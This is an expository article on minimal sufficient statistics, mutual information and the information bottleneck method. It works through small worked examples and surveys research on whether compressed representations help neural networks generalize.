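# Minimal sufficient representations and information compression as a target for learning systems

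## Sufficient statistics, mutual information and the information bottleneck

A minimal sufficient representation keeps all the information in the data that is relevant to a given task, and nothing else. The idea comes from statistics, where it describes the smallest summary of a sample that is still enough to answer a given question. It matters to machine learning because neural networks work by summarizing. Each layer turns the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a new list of numbers, and the network computes its answer from the last list. In 1999 three researchers turned the idea into an optimization problem called the information bottleneck. A well-known and much-contested theory from 2017 holds that neural networks move toward a solution of that problem on their own as they train, and that this is why they perform well on new data.

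Whether the theory is right is a separate question from whether engineers should aim for such compression anyway, but both need some definitions. X is the input, Y is the target (the label a network should predict), and Z is the representation, meaning whatever a network, or one layer of it, computes from X on the way to predicting Y.

### Entropy, mutual information and data processing

The entropy H(X) of a random variable X measures uncertainty about its value. It is the average of log₂(1/p(x)) over the possible values x, weighted by their probabilities p(x), and its unit is the bit. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and three independent tosses have 3 bits. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

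The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. In symbols, I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A), where H(B) is the entropy of B and H(B|A) is the entropy that remains once A is known. For example, a roll of a fair die has about 2.58 bits of entropy. Learning whether the roll was even or odd leaves three possibilities, or about 1.58 bits, so the roll and its parity share exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

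Mutual information is also unchanged by one-to-one relabelling, as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) points out. A scrambled photograph holds as much information as the original, provided someone could in principle undo the scrambling. This causes trouble in practice because mutual information measures what a perfect decoder could recover, which may be far more than the next layer of a network can use.

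Everything else in this section depends on the data processing inequality, which states that if Z is produced from X alone, then I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). Processing X can preserve or lose information about the target Y, but cannot create any. The inequality also implies that I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z), so the representation Z cannot hold more information about the target than about the input.

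### Sufficient and minimal sufficient statistics

In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), the statistician Ronald Fisher wrote that the object of statistical methods is "the reduction of data", which means replacing a mass of figures too large for the mind with a few that carry, ideally, all of the relevant information. He called a statistic, which is any quantity calculated from a sample, sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the unknown parameter. In one of his examples, the average squared deviation from the mean is sufficient for the spread of a normal distribution. The average absolute deviation also gives the right answer as the sample grows, but it discards some of the sample's information and so needs about 14 percent more observations for the same accuracy.

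For example, suppose a coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads, and someone tosses it ten times. The full record is one of 1,024 possible sequences. Each sequence with k heads has probability pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, which doesn't depend on the order of the tosses. So a person who knows there were seven heads learns nothing more about p from hearing which tosses they were. The number of heads is therefore a sufficient statistic for p, and it has only eleven possible values.

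The full record of the ten tosses is trivially sufficient too. So is the pair "heads in the first five tosses, heads in the last five", though it also retains how the heads are split between the two halves, which has no bearing on p. Lehmann and Scheffe (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, wanted the sufficient statistic that reduces the data as far as possible. They defined a sufficient statistic as minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. The total number of heads is minimal. One can compute it from the pair or the full record, but the pair is not minimal because one cannot recover it from the total.

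With a target Y in place of Fisher's parameter, a representation Z of X is sufficient if and only if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), so that the data processing inequality holds with equality. The minimal sufficient representation is the one with the smallest I(X;Z). Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, construct it by putting two inputs in the same group exactly when they imply the same probabilities for Y, and letting Z be the group's label. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had arrived at the same grouping in the 1970s in his work on causation. Shalizi and Crutchfield add that full prediction has to be required before the smallest summary, because minimizing the summary first gives a single group that carries no information about Y.

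What counts as minimal depends on the question, as Fisher recognized. He noted that different information in a sample is relevant if an investigator wants to know only the population's standard deviation, not its mean. He also described a table of smallpox recoveries among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, in which one school of statisticians treated the proportion vaccinated as relevant and others dismissed it.

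The recipe is exact, but it often fails to shrink anything. If labels are at all uncertain, two photographs will seldom imply precisely the same probabilities for every label, so nearly every photograph ends up in a group of its own. Classical statistics has a similar difficulty. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that the size of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample except in one class of distributions, the exponential family, which includes the coin and the normal distribution. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, go further, writing that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. That seems too strong, at least for variables with finitely many values, where the grouping always exists, though for most distributions it is not small.

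### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, approached the problem through lossy compression, which permanently discards some detail. The standard theory of lossy compression, rate-distortion theory, gives the smallest number of bits per message (the rate) for a tolerable amount of error (the distortion). But someone has to define the error beforehand, and for many signals nobody knows how. For example, it is hard to specify which features of a sound wave matter to a listener. They instead used a second variable to define what is relevant. In speech recognition, the relevant part of a recording is the information it contains about the transcript, which has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound. A different part of the same recording would be relevant for identifying the speaker.

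The information bottleneck is then the problem of choosing Z to minimize

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is a lower bound on the average number of bits that a code needs per input. The second is the number of bits of information that Z provides about Y, and β sets the relative weight of the two terms. Unlike a minimal sufficient statistic, Z may depend on X partly at random, and it may lose some of the information about Y if this reduces the first term enough.

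At β = 0 the objective gives prediction no weight, and the best code maps every input to a single point. As β grows, the code becomes more detailed. Shalizi and Crutchfield explain that the method accepts a loss of 1/β bits of predictive information for each one-bit reduction in complexity. They call both the linear trade-off and the value of β ad hoc, which is fair, since nothing in the mathematics favors one value over another. They also conclude that the method should produce the minimal sufficient grouping in the limit as β goes to infinity.

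The placement of β varies between papers. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020), like many later papers, maximizes I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), so a large β means more compression. This β is the reciprocal of the β in the original formula.

The formal solution assigns input x to codeword z with a probability proportional to p(z)·exp(−β D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for Y from x and those from z. Inputs with similar implications for Y therefore tend to share a codeword, and β controls how similar they must be. The codewords' predictions depend in turn on which inputs share them, so Tishby and colleagues update the assignment, the frequency of each codeword and its predictions in turn until nothing changes. This procedure may find only a local optimum. It also needs the full joint distribution of X and Y, which no one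 has for photographs or text. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy judge that solving the problem for complicated distributions seems impossible even numerically, so work on neural networks relies on approximations.

### A worked example with three bits

An example that can be solved exactly shows how these definitions relate. Let X consist of three independent fair bits, A, B and C. Let Y be a copy of A that is flipped with probability 0.1, independently of B and C. The entropy of Y is 1 bit, which falls to 0.469 bits when A is known. So I(X;Y) = 0.531 bits, and no representation of X can contain more information about Y than that.

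| Representation Z | Cost I(X;Z) | Yield I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 2 | Objective at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0.531 | 1.938 | −2.310 |
| A alone | 1 | 0.531 | −0.062 | −4.310 |
| A, flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 | −0.109 | −2.668 |

Lower values of the objective are better. Keeping all three bits is sufficient, with I(X;Z) = 3 bits. Keeping only A is also sufficient, with I(X;Z) = 1 bit, and is minimal because the eight possible inputs fall into two groups with the same implications for Y, one for each value of A. Keeping only B also gives I(X;Z) = 1 bit, since I(X;Z) counts bits regardless of which ones they are, but B is useless for predicting Y.

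Even the minimal sufficient representation contains more information about X than Y does. Of the 1 bit in A, 0.531 bits are about Y. The other 0.469 bits are superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y), which is the information Z provides about X once Y is known. No sufficient representation can remove this information in this example, because it comes from the noise in Y.

The last row of the table is less obvious because it corrupts A on purpose. The corrupted copy keeps 0.469 fewer bits about A than an exact copy and loses only 0.211 bits of prediction, so it is better than an exact copy when β is below about 2.22. Zaidi and colleagues give the exact solution for a fair bit and its noisy copy, and the best code is always the bit flipped with some probability q. This code keeps 1 − h(q) bits about the original bit, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. It gives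 1 − h(r) bits about the noisy copy, where r = 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q is the chance that exactly one of the two flips occurs. With q = 0.1, r is 0.18, and the formulas give the 0.531 and 0.320 bits in the table.

The best q depends on β. When q is near one half, Z is almost pure noise, and each bit of information it keeps about the input provides (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64 bits about the label. This ratio falls as q moves away from one half, so 0.64 is the highest it can be. If β is below 1/0.64, or about 1.56, the best representation therefore keeps nothing. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) studies this threshold in general, and its formula gives the same 1/0.64 for two equally common classes with 10 percent of labels flipped. The threshold can never fall below 1, because Z can't contain more information about the label than about the input.

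This also happens outside small examples. Wu and colleagues trained networks with an approximate bottleneck objective to tell handwritten zeros from ones, after flipping 20 percent of the labels. The networks did no better than random guessing until β passed 3.25, when accuracy rose sharply. Setting β too low therefore produces a useless network even when the dataset is learnable.

As β grows, the optimum approaches an exact copy of A. The best flip probability q is about 0.6 percent at β = 3 and about 0.015 percent at β = 5, and it reaches zero only as β goes to infinity. This is because the bits saved per unit of noise grow without bound as q shrinks toward zero, while the prediction lost per unit of noise stays finite. So in this example the bottleneck at any finite β returns a representation that is slightly less than sufficient, which shows that "minimal sufficient" and "optimal for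 the information bottleneck" are closely related but different targets.

This gradual behaviour depends on the noise in Y. If Y were a perfect copy of A, the best code would keep nothing for any β below 1 and all of A for any β above 1. At exactly 1, keeping none, some or all of A would be equally good. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that whenever the input fully determines the label, varying β does not trace out the trade-off between keeping less information about the input and keeping more about the label. They believe that many, if not most, real classification problems are of this kind.

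### Three things that go by the name of compression

I(X;Z) measures the compression of a representation by how many bits of information about each input Z retains. Writers on learning also use "compression" for at least two other things, and results about one do not carry over to the others without an argument.

Compression can refer to a model's weights, meaning either how few bits it takes to write down the trained network or how little its weights reveal about the examples it trained on. In the three-bit example, the rule "repeat A, with 90 percent confidence" is much shorter than a table with a separate probability for each of the eight inputs, although both make identical predictions. Zaidi and colleagues cite theorems that bound error on new data by the information that a learning algorithm's output contains about its training set. Those theorems concern compression of the weights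 and place no limit on I(X;Z).

A predictor can also compress data. If a model gives probability p to the outcome that occurs, a suitable code can store that outcome in about log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Storing a long run of Y values takes 1 bit per value with no other information, but 0.469 bits per value with A and the right rule. The saving of 0.531 bits per value equals I(X;Y).

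The length of a mapping's description does not determine how much the mapping compresses its input. A layer that passes its input through unchanged has a very short description but does not compress the representation at all. A lookup table that maps a million memorized photographs to ten labels reduces each photograph to a few bits, but the table needs an enormous description and cannot label a new photograph.

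### From the bottleneck to deep networks

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the information bottleneck to neural networks. Each layer of a simple network receives its input only from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality, information about the label cannot increase from one layer to the next. They stated the goal of supervised learning as finding an approximate minimal sufficient statistic of the input. They also proposed plotting each layer by I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), on what they called the information plane, and comparing it with the best trade-off that the data allow.

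Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression is linked to generalization, meaning performance on new data. They relied on an earlier theorem that bounds how much I(Z;Y) measured on n training examples can exceed its true value. The bound is proportional to K/√n, where K is the number of values that Z can take. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with 2 to the power I(X;Z), so that each extra bit of I(X;Z) doubles the bound, and concluded, "Compression is thus necessary for generalization". The theorem doesn't establish this, because it bounds only the worst-case error, and the actual error can be small even when the bound is large.

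The paper reports no trained network, so the path of the layers in its diagram is a hypothesis. The two authors saw no reason to think that existing training methods would reach the optimum, and they called for new methods that would. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used training experiments to turn the proposal into a claim about what ordinary training already does.

Three claims have travelled together ever since, and they need different evidence.

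The claim that networks compress is the empirical claim that I(X;Z) falls during ordinary training, even though the training objective has no term that penalizes it. Sound measurements could settle whether this is true.

Observing networks as they train cannot establish that compression causes generalization, because both might result from a common cause. The evidence has to come from theorems, or from experiments that change the amount of compression and hold everything else fixed.

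The claim that designers should aim for minimality is about what to build. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun offer a mild form of it when they present the minimal sufficient statistic as one possible definition of a good representation, and engineers act on it whenever they add a bottleneck term to a training objective. The claim could hold even if ordinary networks never compress, since a designer can impose compression. It could also be wrong even if compression improves performance on the current task. In the three-bit example, a system that has kept only A is no use when the next task requires B.

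## Theory: what a minimal sufficient representation depends on

Which representation is minimal depends on the target Y, the loss function used to score predictions, and the kind of predictor that will use the representation.

A minimal sufficient representation also depends on what the predictor already knows. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026), a paper on communication systems, calls a representation sufficient if the raw input adds no information about the target beyond what the representation and the predictor's own context provide together. In the three-bit example, a predictor that already has A therefore needs nothing from the input. The paper adds that minimality refers to information content, not size, so a minimal representation can still be a long list of numbers.

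### Different losses need different groupings

Suppose there are three equally likely inputs, for which Y = 1 has probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. How many of them does a representation have to tell apart?

| Task | Groups of inputs | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the likelier label | {0.9, 0.6} and {0.2} | 0.918 | 0.206 |
| Act only if the probability exceeds 0.7 | {0.9} and {0.6, 0.2} | 0.918 | 0.184 |
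| Report the probability | {0.9}, {0.6} and {0.2} | 1.585 | 0.267 |

Under zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the best policy is to name the likelier label. That label is 1 for two of the inputs, so they can share a code. Log loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability stated for the outcome that occurred. Its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are accurate, so all three inputs need separate codes.

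A threshold of 0.7 arises when mistakes have unequal costs, for example when deleting a genuine email costs 7 and letting a junk email through costs 3. Deleting is then worthwhile only if the probability of junk is above 0.7. This task also needs two groups and 0.918 bits, but it groups the emails differently, so neither code can replace the other. A filter with only the zero-one code would delete the emails with a 0.6 chance of being junk, raising the average cost from 1.03 to 1.37.

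Sevetlidis (2026) gives the general definition in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*. A representation is Bayes-sufficient for a given distribution and loss if some predictor that sees only the representation can always take an action with the lowest expected loss. If every input has a single best action, grouping the inputs by that action produces what Sevetlidis calls the Bayes quotient. A Bayes-sufficient representation never merges inputs from different groups, and a minimal one records only the group. Squared loss requires the expected value of Y for each input, while log loss requires the probability of every label.

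For log loss, the Bayes quotient is therefore the same as the grouping by implied probabilities in the previous section. The information bottleneck implicitly uses log loss, because I(Z;Y) is the largest reduction in expected log loss that Z makes possible. At a high enough β, the bottleneck uses an extra 0.667 bits to separate the 0.9 input from the 0.6 input, even if the system outputs only a label.

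When two actions are tied for best on an input, there may be no unique minimal representation. If the middle input had a probability of exactly 0.5, either label would be optimal for it under zero-one loss, so it could share a code with either neighbor, giving two equally small representations. Sevetlidis handles such ties by requiring only that inputs sharing a code have at least one best action in common.

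Sevetlidis tested these ideas on a synthetic distribution with ten equally likely states. Each state has a sign, which determines the more likely label, and one of five levels, which determines that label's probability, from 0.55 to 0.95. A representation of the sign alone allows the best possible accuracy, but its expected log loss is 0.811 bits, compared with 0.727 bits for the sign and level together. Adding an irrelevant variable with seven values changes neither the best possible accuracy nor the best possible log loss. With 10,000 training examples, predictors that received the irrelevant variable had slightly higher log loss (0.732 bits compared with 0.728), which Sevetlidis attributes to the larger number of probabilities they had to estimate. This is only weak evidence for minimality because the margins of error overlap.

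Sevetlidis then trained neural networks on noisy inputs from the same distribution, froze them, and trained a probe (a second, simple classifier) to recover the level from each network's representation. Both the loss and the width of the network affected what it kept. The probe did no better than chance (20 percent accuracy) on a narrow network trained to name the likelier label, but it reached 31 percent on a wide network with the same training and 48 percent on a wide network trained to predict the probability.

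The last experiment used photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife images, covering 277 species in 40 families. Someone who knew only an animal's family and always guessed the same species for it would be right about 14 percent of the time. A linear probe on a network trained only to recognize families identified the species 43 percent of the time when the representation had 512 numbers, and 32 percent when it had 64. The probe's accuracy on families was slightly higher with 64 numbers (82 percent against 79). Even the narrow network therefore kept much more information than it needed to recognize families. Much of that information probably came from earlier training on a general image collection, because the probe identified the species 46 percent of the time before the network had any training on families.

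### Information that a predictor can use

A linear probe measures only the information that a linear classifier can extract, which can be far less than the mutual information. In the three-bit example, we can replace (A, B) with (A XOR B, B), where A XOR B is 1 if the two bits differ. This recoding is reversible, so I(Z;Y) is still 0.531 bits. But each of the new bits is independent of A, and a linear classifier can only add up their separate contributions, so it does no better than chance.

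*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that takes this into account. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The V-information from Z to Y is the reduction in log loss that the best predictor in V achieves when it receives Z. For the recoded pair, it is zero when V is the family of linear classifiers. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

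V-information does not obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as its plain text, though no practical reader can use it until decryption makes that information usable. V-information therefore describes what a network's layers do better than mutual information does, since no layer can have more mutual information with the label than the raw pixels have. V-information is also easier to estimate from samples, with an error bound that depends on the complexity of the family V.

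The choice of predictor also matters when researchers test for sufficiency. The raw input is always sufficient, so a powerful decoder can make the best possible prediction from a network that merely copies its input. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) concludes that researchers looking for networks that represent probabilities must also test for minimality.

*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) redefines both sufficiency and minimality in terms of V-information. A representation Z is V-sufficient if it gives predictors in V as much usable information about the label as any representation could. Minimality depends on whether a predictor in V can use Z to tell apart examples with the same label. For example, each photograph of a dog could be assigned an arbitrary 0 or 1. If no predictor in V can predict these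 numbers from Z, whatever the assignment, Z is V-minimal.

Dubois and colleagues prove that if Z is both V-sufficient and V-minimal, every classifier in V that minimizes its training loss also achieves the lowest possible test loss. The proof assumes that the input determines the label and that Z meets both conditions on the true distribution, including photographs outside the training set. The second assumption moves much of the problem of generalization from the classifier to the encoder (the part of the network that computes Z), which has to map unseen dogs to the same place as familiar ones. They acknowledge that an encoder can only approximate this from finite data.

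In their practical version, several extra classifiers learn to predict arbitrary labels within each class while the encoder learns to make them fail. To test it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they searched for classifiers that fit the training data but did as badly as possible on the test data. The worst had a log loss of 1.41 with their method, 1.82 with a standard approximation to the ordinary bottleneck and 10.23 with no safeguard against overfitting. They chose this setup to match the theory. In ordinary classification, their method did a little worse than dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

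They also trained 562 image networks with varied settings and measured how well the later layers of each could predict arbitrary labels from an earlier layer. This ability had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the gap between training and test accuracy, compared with 0.39 for the best of four existing measures. The correlation doesn't show that V-minimality caused the smaller gaps.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) does without a target. It defines a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, whether or not any particular task needs that structure. This measure may help in choosing training data, but it cannot determine what a minimal representation should discard, because information is irrelevant only relative to a target.

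### Minimality and invariance

The best theoretical argument for minimality is a theorem about nuisances, such as lighting or camera angle, which change the input but have no bearing on the label. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance N as any variable that affects X and is independent of Y. A representation is invariant to N if I(Z;N) = 0. They prove that for any sufficient representation that depends on N only through X,

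I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y), so a designer who removes it also limits how much information Z can contain about every nuisance, without having to list the nuisances.

The proof uses the fact that Z comes from X alone. This means I(X;Z) is at least I(Z;Y,N), the information Z holds about Y and N together, which equals I(Z;N) plus I(Z;Y|N), the information Z provides about the label once N is known. Since Y and N are independent, I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y), which equals I(X;Y) because Z is sufficient. So I(X;Z) is at least I(Z;N) + I(X;Y), and subtracting I(X;Y) from both sides gives the result.

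Achille and Soatto also show that some nuisance comes within H(Y|X) of the bound, where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. If the input determines the label, this gap is zero, and a sufficient representation is invariant to all nuisances if and only if it is minimal. They argue that H(Y|X) is usually zero or negligible.

A minimal sufficient representation may have to keep a nuisance. Suppose two classes are equally common and half of the photographs in each are blurred. The class a photograph appears to show is correct with probability 0.9 if the photograph is sharp and 0.7 if it is blurred. Blur is independent of the label, so it meets the definition of a nuisance. But under log loss, the best prediction gives the apparent class a probability of 0.9 for a sharp photograph and 0.7 for a blurred one, so every sufficient representation has to record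 the blur. Under zero-one loss, the representation can drop the blur, because the best guess is the apparent class either way.

The requirement that nuisances be independent of the label also limits the theorem. If every cow in the data stands on grass and no other animal does, grass is not a nuisance. A representation that records only whether there is grass would be minimal and sufficient, but it would fail on a cow at the beach. Achille and Soatto considered a looser definition, under which a variable is a nuisance if it adds no information about the label once the input is known. They rejected it because, when the input determines the label, every variable would be a nuisance.

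They illustrated the idea with a network trained to recognize 40 attributes of faces. A second network reconstructed each face from the first network's representation. As they raised the penalty on information in the weights, the reconstructions kept the expression and sex of the original face but showed increasingly random backgrounds and hairstyles.

### When the input determines the label

The theorem is simplest when the input determines the label, but the information bottleneck works poorly in that case. The minimal sufficient representation is then just the label. For ten equally common digits, it contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits and no information about slant, thickness or which digits look alike.

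The bottleneck curve plots the highest achievable I(Z;Y) for each allowed value of I(X;Z). Kolchinsky and colleagues show that when the input determines the label, the curve is two straight lines. It rises with a slope of 1 until both quantities equal H(Y), the entropy of the label, and is flat from there on. No representation can lie above these lines, since I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z) or H(Y). A code that outputs the correct label with some probability, and a fixed symbol otherwise, can reach any point on the rising line.

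This shape explains why varying β does not trace the curve. Kolchinsky and colleagues maximize I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). On an ordinary curve, the slope falls gradually and the maximum lies where it equals β, so each β picks out a different point. Here the only slopes are 1 and 0, so every β between 0 and 1 picks out the corner where the two lines meet. This is convenient for a designer who wants exactly the minimal sufficient representation, since any β in that range works, but it is a problem for one who wants to give up some accuracy for more compression.

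Kolchinsky and colleagues fix this by penalizing the square of I(X;Z), which gives a unique solution for each β. They tested both objectives on handwritten digits, adding noise to the representation because I(X;Z) can be infinite in a network without noise. The ordinary objective produced only three solutions: no compression, one cluster per digit, and a single cluster for everything. The collapse to a single cluster happened at a β of about 0.45, although in theory it should happen at 1. The squared objective produced ten, six, three or one clusters, depending on β.

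The clusters were largely arbitrary, however. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs grouped the digits differently. The objective does not favor merging similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, over merging dogs with teapots, because I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) depend on how common the merged classes are and not on whether they look alike. A code that discards the label some of the time scores just as well as one that merges classes.

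If a deep network labels all its training examples correctly, its last layer must contain all H(Y) bits about their labels, and by the data processing inequality so must every earlier layer. Later layers can hold less information about the input than earlier ones, but no less about the labels. All of these results hold approximately when the input nearly determines the labels.

### Separating the representation from its rate

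Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proves that replacing the input with any sufficient statistic leaves the whole bottleneck curve unchanged. In the three-bit example, one can discard B and C at the start, whatever the value of β, and still reach every optimal trade-off by adding noise to A. An encoder that uses B and C wastes exactly as many bits as it uses to distinguish inputs with the same value of A. Armstrong credits Harremoës and Tishby with a brief version of the result in 2007, and stresses that sufficiency has to be checked separately for each task.

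Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, start from the case where X and Y are jointly Gaussian, for which the exact solution has long been known. The best encoder projects the input onto a fixed set of directions, multiplies each projection by a gain, and adds noise. With β on the prediction term again, the squared gain for a direction is

(βρ² − 1)/(1 − ρ²)

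when this is positive, and zero otherwise. Here ρ is the correlation between that direction of the input and the matching direction of the target. The directions do not depend on β at all. A direction with ρ = 0.8 switches on at β = 1/0.64, or about 1.56, which is also the threshold for the fair bit and its noisy copy in the previous section, whose correlation is 0.8. A direction with ρ = 0.5 stays off until β = 4. At β = 5 the encoder spends about 1.4 bits on the stronger direction and 0.2 on the weaker one.

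For other distributions, Tavakoli and Bose consider a system that computes a fixed representation F(X) and then compresses it by an amount that depends on β. The loss from separating these steps depends on the sufficiency deficit, I(X;Y) − I(F(X);Y), which is the information about the label that F discards. If the deficit is zero and the compressor is flexible enough, separation causes no loss at any β. For finite inputs, the loss at the worst β is at least the deficit. In the example with three inputs, the code for the likelier label has a deficit of 0.061 bits, so a system that has to output probabilities would eventually lose at least that much if this code were frozen.

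Their upper bound on the loss is much weaker because, for small deficits, it grows roughly as the square root of the deficit. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they estimate a deficit of only 0.036 bits, but the bound is 0.85 bits, compared with the network's entire log loss of 1.32 bits. The deficit estimate is also uncertain because it is the difference between two upper bounds.

The condition on the compressor matters even in simple cases. When the label is a noisy XOR of two input bits, the XOR is sufficient. But a compressor that adds Gaussian noise to the XOR cannot reach the optimum at intermediate values of β, because the optimal compressor occasionally flips the bit instead.

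Tavakoli and Bose compared the two designs on four image datasets at eight levels of compression. For the separated design, they trained one network per dataset with no compression penalty, froze it, and fitted a small compressor and decoder for each level. For the other design, they trained a whole network with a bottleneck penalty for each level. The separated design averaged 65.6 percent accuracy, compared with 57.3 percent for the other. It also used roughly an eighth of the estimated training computation and half the training time. A single network that received the compression level as an input reached 60.9 percent.

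Most of the separated design's advantage came at strong compression, where the networks trained with a penalty nearly collapsed. At the weakest compression, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points, and the separated design's log loss was about 0.18 bits higher. The same penalty led the two designs to keep different amounts of information. The separated design was more stable and needed fewer resources, but when Tavakoli and Bose compared the two at equal measured rates, the networks trained as a whole had the lower log loss above roughly 4 bits.

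## Theory: whether compression bounds generalization error

Even without measurements of trained networks, a theorem could support the claim that compression causes generalization. It would have to bound the generalization gap (a model's loss on new data minus its loss on its training data) in terms of how much information the representation keeps. The theorem that Tishby and Zaslavsky relied on concerns the error in an estimate of I(Z;Y), not the generalization gap.

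### The conjectured bound

In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby conjectured that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n].

The idea behind the bound is to count classifiers. A learner that chooses from a small set of classifiers has little room to overfit, and a standard result bounds its generalization gap by a similar formula, with the logarithm of the number of classifiers in place of 2^I(X;Z). Loosely speaking, a representation Z that keeps I(X;Z) bits has 2^I(X;Z) different values. For two classes, a decoder (the part of the network that turns Z into a prediction) gives each value one of two labels. There are therefore 2^(2^I(X;Z)) possible decoders, and the logarithm of this number is proportional to 2^I(X;Z).

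If this bound were right, removing one bit from the representation would lower the limit on the generalization gap about as much as doubling the training set. A minimal sufficient representation of ten equally common classes has 3.32 bits, so with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, its gap would be at most 0.012. The limit would be 0.10 at 10 bits and about 3.2 at 20 bits, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound would therefore be useful only for representations that are already close to minimal.

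*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) shows that the counting argument fails even if the encoder is fixed before anyone sees the training data. Entropy is an average number of bits, so a variable can have low entropy and still take an enormous number of values. Suppose Z takes one value 99 percent of the time and otherwise takes one of about 2^92 equally likely rare values. Its entropy is only 1 bit, but no training set could cover the rare values. To get its error far below 1 percent, a learner would have to know something about them in advance.

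They prove a corrected bound for fixed encoders, in which the number of examples needed to keep the generalization gap at or below ε grows as 2^(6H/ε), where H is the entropy of the representation. Reducing H therefore lowers this number exponentially. But the 1/ε in the exponent makes the number extremely large for small gaps, and examples like the one above show that a better proof could not remove this dependence on 1/ε.

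Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues argue that a photograph's many parts are not enough to place it in a "typical set" of about 2^H sequences with similar probabilities. Long sequences of independent parts nearly always fall in such a set only if their entropy, H, grows without limit. For example, a string of 2^30 independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 2^−30, has about 31 bits of entropy. A typical string would contain exactly one 1, but about 26 percent of strings contain more than one and about 37 percent contain none.

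### An encoder that memorizes

Training the encoder on the same data causes a worse problem. An encoder for photographs of cats and dogs could store all 50,000 training photographs with their labels. It would then output the stored label for any photograph it had stored, and choose "cat" or "dog" for any other photograph by an arbitrary rule unrelated to the animal.

This representation has only two values, so I(X;Z) is at most 1 bit. It also has all the information about the label on the training data, so it solves the bottleneck problem exactly on that data. The conjectured bound implies a generalization gap below 0.008, but the true gap is 0.5 because the encoder makes no errors on the training photographs and gets half of all new ones wrong.

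Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give the general form of this counterexample. The conjecture accounts for the number of possible decoders but not the number of possible encoders, and here the encoder does all the memorizing. Limiting I(X;Z) doesn't help, because it restricts how many bits the encoder outputs, not how complicated the rule for choosing them can be. Ordinary training adjusts every layer of a deep network, so the conjecture leaves out the usual case, in which the encoder is also learned.

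Some earlier theorems hold for trained encoders, but only because they require enormous training sets. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that these bounds contain a constant larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest possible input. The constant is therefore at least the number of possible inputs, which is 2^784 for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. The number of examples required grows with the square of the constant. A training set that large would include practically every possible image, leaving almost no unseen images to generalize to.

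### A bound with a term for the encoder

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove two theorems that repair the conjecture. For an encoder chosen independently of the training data, they show that, with high probability, the gap is at most roughly

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n],

up to factors that they describe as growing at most logarithmically with n. This covers the common practice of taking a network trained on a large public dataset, freezing its early layers and training only the last few on a new task.

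In the formula, unlike in the conjecture, the gap depends on the number of bits rather than on 2 raised to that number, and only the superfluous bits, I(X;Z|Y), count. The second change matters because I(X;Z|Y) can reach zero while Z keeps the information about the label, whereas I(X;Z) can't.

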